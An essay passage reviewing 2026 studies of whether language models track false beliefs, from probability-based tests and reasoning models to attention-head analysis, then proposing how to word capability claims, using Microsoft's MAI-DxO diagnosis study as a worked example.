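#### Results from 41 open models

Some denials are well supported for particular models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 short passages to 41 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each passage describes someone moving an object from one place to another, either in front of its owner or while the owner is away. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

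log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

The log odds should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it. For example, probabilities of 0.3 for the original place and 0.1 for the new one give about 1.1 with natural logarithms. This method doesn't require a model to understand a question or explain an answer, so it avoids some of the obstacles that Millière and Rathkopf describe.

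In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds shifted significantly in the right direction depending on whether the owner had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Many of these models seem unable to track beliefs, at least in this kind of story. But larger models did better, and Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, which they thought might well do better still. The study therefore doesn't justify saying that language models in general can't track beliefs. People were right 82.7 per cent of the time, so occasional mistakes aren't enough to show that a system can't do it.

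#### Reasoning models and altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested newer models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with and without thinking. Nearly all of them got full marks on standard false-belief stories. The researchers also wrote 14 new problems based on Ullman's changes. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with thinking and 7 without.

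De Haan and colleagues attribute the gain to robustness. They think the models already had most of the necessary skill but that an odd prompt could easily throw them off, and that thinking helps them find the right solution more reliably. In one problem, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking turned off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys himself. This fits their explanation, although the question may also have given it a hint.

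In the result sense, robustness is a large part of the ability. A friend who could work out what you believe but usually didn't would be a poor judge of your beliefs. The reason for a model's failures matters more when deciding how to improve it, because a model that has the skill but uses it unreliably may not need to learn anything new.

No model solved the four problems about transparent containers or about things lying on other things rather than in them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude called it a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the problems require picturing the scene. In this example, Adu would see the flower on entering the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes the related point that models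 trained only on language have never seen a transparent bag.

Neither point explains the failures very well. People blind from birth have never seen a transparent bag either, but they can understand that a sighted person can see into one. The models may have recognised a familiar story and given its usual answer, though de Haan and colleagues doubt this. Human results on the same problems would also help, since earlier research found that adults sometimes fail altered versions too. Someone could reasonably answer that Adu will go to the chest first.

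#### A test that doesn't require a human mind

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by not requiring a model to think as people do. They test whether a May 2024 version of GPT-4o has any single, consistent account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions.

In their first setting, a character stands beside a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. A character who thinks the box holds only a fruit they dislike should cross the room. In the second setting, the character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, and genres replace fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents.

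GPT-4o's predictions about what the character would do mostly resembled those of a simple formula for human reasoning, but its matching predictions in the two settings correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and desires from an action, its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the settings, but those about desires correlated at only 0.18. Its inferences also didn't consistently fit its predictions. For example, if a model infers from someone's crossing the room that they like oranges and dislike apples, it should predict that a person with that preference and the same beliefs about the containers will cross the room.

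Inconsistency across tasks is a much better reason to deny that a model has a capability than the fact that it isn't human, because it affects whether the model's judgements can be relied on in a new situation. But Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1 and report no results from people on the same tasks. People might not be perfectly consistent either, since walking 50 steps isn't much like waiting an extra 85 minutes. The researchers predict similar results from other models, but they tested only one.

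#### Acting on a belief

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may also correctly state what someone believes and then fail to use that knowledge when it acts. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested models in games against a computer opponent. In one game, the player decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to more sophisticated opponents and did better than people.

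GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points a round in the inspection game, significantly less than people did. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice first, it earned 27.8, which was not significantly different from the human result. Someone who saw only the first score might wrongly conclude that GPT-4.1 couldn't compete with people. But a higher score doesn't always mean that a model is better at predicting the other player. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4, although it predicted the employer's choices less accurately than chance.

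### What happens inside the models

These studies infer a model's method from its answers. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) instead looks inside two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. It uses three kinds of problem about whether a record is out of date. In the first, a person doesn't see a food truck move. In the second, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third is a few lines of Python code that either copy a list or give it a second name, and then change the original. The copy keeps the old values, while the second name leads to the new ones.

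A model has many attention heads, and each performs its own version of the weighting operation described earlier. Sahin and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a problem. For each head, they copied the head's output from one run into the other and measured how far the answer shifted. In Qwen, heads in the middle layers detected whether the record differed from the present state of the world, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

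Mostly the same middle heads mattered for all three kinds of problem. Their effects on the belief stories correlated at 0.90 with their effects on the Python problems. The researchers then changed the activity of 22 of these heads while the model was reading a belief story. A change taken from the photograph problems shifted the answer slightly more than one taken from the belief stories, and a change taken from the Python problems had about 75 per cent as much effect.

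One region of the human brain responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and many neuroscientists take this as evidence that people have specialised machinery for thinking about minds. So it may be true here that the model doesn't use the process people use, although Sahin and colleagues didn't rule out that other parts of the model deal only with beliefs.

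The finding still doesn't show that the models can't track beliefs. A false belief is an outdated record of the world, so a general method for handling outdated records is a sensible way to handle one. If neuroscientists discovered that some people used the same brain region for beliefs and photographs, nobody would say that those people had no idea what others believed. The finding does suggest where to look for failures. The stories had a simple structure and only two possible places, and Sahin and colleagues haven't tested stories in which Alice has a belief about what Bob believes, or in which a character's beliefs change several times.

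### A fair test for denial

Before denying that a system has an ability, it helps to ask whether the same reason would count against a person having it, and whether it predicts other failures.

| Ground for denial | Would it count against a person? | Does it predict failure elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| It had seen the answers | Yes | Yes, on new questions |
| It ignores the fact that a bag is transparent | Yes | Yes, in other stories where someone can see the truth |
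| Its judgements change when films replace fruit | Probably | Yes, in other new settings |
| It handles beliefs and photographs in the same way | No | Possibly, for beliefs about beliefs |
| It only predicts text | The question hardly arises | Not without further evidence |

The two questions can have different answers. Some grounds for denying a word to a model, such as that it learned everything from text, could never apply to a person. It would be unfair to dismiss such a ground, or to treat it as decisive, for that reason alone. If a critic uses it to predict which problems a model will get wrong, and the model gets them wrong, the critic has found a real limit. If the model gets them right, the critic should give up the denial or explain what else the word requires.

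A sound denial also applies only to the models tested. GPT-3.5's mistakes with transparent bags and GPT-4o's inconsistent judgements about fruit and films are no evidence about the leading models of December 2026. Anyone making the same claim about a newer model has to run the tests again.

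## How to word a claim about what a system can do

Critics of AI vocabulary have proposed several ways to avoid misleading claims about what a system can do, from defining words like "reasoning" more carefully to giving them up. All of these have drawbacks, and some keep writers from overstating a system's abilities but lead them to deny abilities without good reason.

### Defining the word first

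*Rigor in AI* divides rigour into six parts. AI researchers mostly focus on one, the correct use of methods. Another is conceptual rigour, which requires researchers to state clearly which construct they are studying and to show that it is appropriate and well justified. They should do this before they measure anything, because good statistics can't make up for an unclear definition of what is being tested. If they write the definition afterwards, it may only describe what the test questions happened to cover.

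The name needs the same care. A researcher who studies false statements, for example, can call them that instead of "hallucinations".

Defining the term is the easiest remedy, and Bean and colleagues also recommend it to benchmark developers. But when a journalist uses the term in a headline, readers don't see the paper's definition. Other experts may not accept the definition either.

### Narrower words and familiar ones

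*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recommends descriptions that are specific to one capacity and no stronger than the evidence for it. For example, the review defines an "agentic tool" as a system that can pursue goals with some independence, within objectives and limits that people set. The definition leaves out human-like intentions and moral responsibility, but a reader who doesn't look it up may still infer them from the word "agentic".

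Descriptions can also become so narrow that they predict nothing. "It answered these 300 questions correctly" is safe to write, but someone deciding whether to use the system wants to know how it will do on other questions. Capability words are useful because they make that prediction.

Another option is to keep the familiar word and state the intended meaning. In a May 2026 blog post, *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman discusses a defence of this by John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wrote in 1983 that describing a machine in human terms can make sense if any other wording would be less convenient. When people say that the dog wants to go out, listeners know they don't mean that the dog reflects on its own desires.

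Hullman thinks researchers had no good reason to call a model's text "reasoning" beyond wishing to see reasoning. But she finds it unscientific to declare that only humans can reason or have beliefs, because nobody can draw a non-arbitrary line. Even researchers who study people's beliefs end up settling for the probabilities people give when asked. Her main worry about McCarthy's approach is that we are bad at noticing when we have gone from treating a system as if it had beliefs to assuming that it does. A suicidal person may be worse off for assuming that a chatbot fully understands their situation, even if the word "understands" is convenient for programmers.

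The philosopher Keith Frankish, whom Hullman discusses, would credit a chatbot with only one desire, to play a game of human-like conversation. He thinks this lets us predict its behavior as well as we need to. On this view, we should expect a retired model to write things like a request for its own blog, and we needn't conclude from the request that it wants to be read.

*It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024) defends the term "AI" on practical grounds. Simon Willison, a software developer, had been writing "large language models" instead. The term was accurate, but most people didn't know it, so he found himself explaining it at the start of every article. When models began to handle images, some people switched to "large multimodal models", which also needed explaining. He accepts that "AI" makes people think of science fiction, and that they may then trust a system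 with decisions it shouldn't make, but he doesn't think avoiding the word prevents this.

Two days later Willison called the post clumsily written and asked people to read a follow-up instead. His point about the drawbacks of unfamiliar terms is still good, but it applies better to the name of a field than to the name of an ability. "This program is AI" mostly identifies a kind of technology, while "this program reasons" describes what the program can do. Willison also proposed telling people that ChatGPT "isn't AGI", which he thought was beyond debate. Two years later Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence, so anyone who uses that disclaimer now has to define AGI.

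### New words and mechanical ones

Hullman would like writers to say "so-called reasoning" or "fake reasoning", or to call the chain of thought a "human story", which draws attention to the person interpreting it. A writer who says "fake reasoning" asserts that the text isn't reasoning, which is the point in dispute. "So-called reasoning" is a weaker claim, but it casts the same doubt on every model, whatever the evidence about that model.

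New words also create more jangles. If researchers write that people reason and models perform "trace generation", readers will tend to infer two abilities from the two names, even if no test can separate them. The review of anthropomorphism may add another jangle. It proposes "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in text that merely resembles human communication, and also lists the older "ELIZA effect", which means reading more understanding into a program than its mechanisms justify. The definitions aren't identical, but wrongly believing that a chatbot understands your grief is an example of both.

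Rehak (2021), in *The Language Labyrinth*, goes further and objects to most mental vocabulary for machines, including "learning", "recognition", "action" and "autonomy". Rehak prefers to say that developers "configure" a neural network rather than train it, because human learning involves motives, teachers and a culture, and a network, unlike a person, never gets bored with its data. Rehak accepts that the usual words do no harm among specialists, but warns that officials who hear that a system "understands" may let it decide who gets social benefits or how a court case ends.

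That danger is real, but "configure" misleads in the other direction. People usually configure things whose settings they know, such as a heating timer, while training can produce abilities that nobody chose or foresaw. Rehak describes a neural network as a simple program with a very complex configuration file. That description fits both a network that can't add and the one that disproved the unit distance conjecture, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

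Mental vocabulary is also very hard to avoid. The review of anthropomorphism points out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" may encourage people to imagine a speaker with intentions. Removing every such hint would mean giving up some of the most common verbs in English.

It usually seems best to keep the familiar word and include enough of the evidence beside it to show readers how much the word covers.

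### The parts of a complete claim

A swimming certificate does this well. It might record that a child swam 50 metres in a heated pool without a float. Nobody needs a theory of swimming to understand it, and nobody concludes that the child would be safe in a rough sea. A claim about an AI system needs a little more:

| Part | What to state | What readers may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
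| Tasks | What the system had to do | That the test covers everything its name suggests |
| Conditions and tools | The version, the help it had and how researchers marked the answers | That the system did it all alone, or that it failed for lack of ability |
| Success rate | The share it got right, and out of how many | That one success means reliability, or one failure means inability |
| Comparison group | Who else did the tasks, and with what help | That "human level" means the level of the best humans |
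| Sense | Whether the word refers to results or also to the process | That right answers prove a human-like method |
| Extent | Which untested cases the finding should cover, and why | That it covers whatever the word covers in people |

A demand profile is more informative about the tasks than the benchmark's name. The last part is the hardest to write because it is a prediction and may turn out wrong. If a writer leaves it out, readers will make their own prediction, so the omission doesn't make the claim more cautious.

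A claim with all six parts takes several sentences, and many people will read only the first. The headline should therefore contain whatever would most change a reader's mind about the result, with the rest immediately below.

### A worked example: "medical superintelligence"

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft announced a study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, had diagnosed simulated cases much more accurately than generalist physicians. "Building" describes an aim, so the title doesn't strictly claim that superintelligence has arrived, but it doesn't indicate how close Microsoft is either. If we replaced "superintelligence" with a meaningless name like McDermott's G0034, the title would tell us only that the company is building something medical.

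#### Tasks and conditions

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test. The system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it chooses to give a final diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case record and makes up a realistic result if the record doesn't contain the one requested. A judge scores the final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

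SDBench is much closer to a doctor's work than the usual multiple-choice exam. Dominic King of Microsoft told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*). But SDBench still begins with a summary, though an unhelpful one, and it doesn't require anyone to examine a frightened patient or decide whether to believe them.

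A full description should also name the model inside the system. MAI-DxO organises other companies' models into a simulated panel of doctors. Much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Calling the system "Microsoft's AI" therefore gives Microsoft some credit that belongs to OpenAI.

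#### Success rate and comparison group

The system was right in 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80 per cent against 47 per cent. With about 300 hard cases, chance in the selection of cases could move the 83 per cent score by about four points either way, which is much less than the 47-point gap.

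The ratio between the scores is less dependable. The Korean article *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than doctors") (Park, 2026) reports that physicians without textbooks or the internet got only 22 per cent of the hard cases right. So the system was either 2.3 times or nearly four times as accurate as the physicians, depending on what they were allowed to look up. In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had announced a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians, for a system that scored up to 85 per cent. The system's score is about the same in both announcements, so the ratio is smaller for physicians with references almost entirely because they scored higher. Giving the system's percentage and the physicians' percentage avoids the problem.

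The physicians also worked alone. Park and Sizov both repeat a caveat from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. The study didn't include them, so it can't show whether the system is better or worse than they are.

#### Sense and extent

In the result sense, MAI-DxO can clearly diagnose written cases. Whether it reasons as a good clinician does is a separate question. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, which found that language models were very accurate at final diagnoses but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider along the way. The study didn't test MAI-DxO. The questions and tests MAI-DxO chooses are some evidence about its process, but its 83 per cent score is for final answers.

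The finding should extend to similar written cases, provided the models weren't trained on the ones in the study. The *New England Journal* publishes its cases, so a complete claim would include an explanation of how the researchers ruled this out. The emergency cases are less of a concern because they come from hospital records that require permission to use.

Extending the finding to hospitals is a bigger step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft's next study, with a Boston hospital, will test whether the system can prioritise patients in emergency waiting rooms. GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers are calling for standardised tests that reflect the complexity of real clinics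 before hospitals use such systems.

#### The rewritten claim

Put together, the parts give something like this:

> In a simulation, Microsoft's MAI-DxO asked questions, ordered tests, then gave a diagnosis. It was right in 83 per cent of very hard published cases, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians working alone with textbooks and the internet. In more typical emergency cases it was right 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the physicians. The study did not include specialists or show whether patients would do better.

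Other researchers can check this version and try to repeat the result, which nobody can do with "superintelligence". It is also about seventy words long instead of three, and it no longer mentions Microsoft's ambition. The company could state that separately, for instance, "We hope to build AI that diagnoses better than any doctor."

Journalists had to fit the result into a headline. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) has a headline that widens the comparison to "real doctors", and the simulation appears only in the line below. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) is better and about as short, though the shorter title for the browser tab drops "generalist". Changing "complex" to "simulated" in Revell's headline would cover both sets of cases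 and include the most important limit without adding a word.

#### Does the rewrite understate the result?

A careful rewrite can still be unfair to the system. The EconoTimes headline is accurate, but it omits the physicians' score of 36 per cent. Without that score, readers can't judge the system's 83 per cent, which would be poor if physicians had scored 95. Leaving out the emergency cases would also be unfair, because it would suggest that the system is good only at medical curiosities.

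The phrase "in a simulation" limits what we can conclude about hospitals, but the physicians also worked on simulated cases, so it is no reason to discount the system's score and not theirs. If one of those physicians had scored 83 per cent while the others averaged 36, their colleagues would call them a brilliant diagnostician, at least on simulated cases. The rewrite is therefore right to use "diagnosis" without quotation marks or "so-called".

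The claim does leave out the lower cost of the system's tests. Lapid reports that its investigations cost less than the physicians' did, which is an achievement because a doctor could raise their accuracy by ordering every test available. The claim should add: "Its tests also cost less, by the study's estimates."
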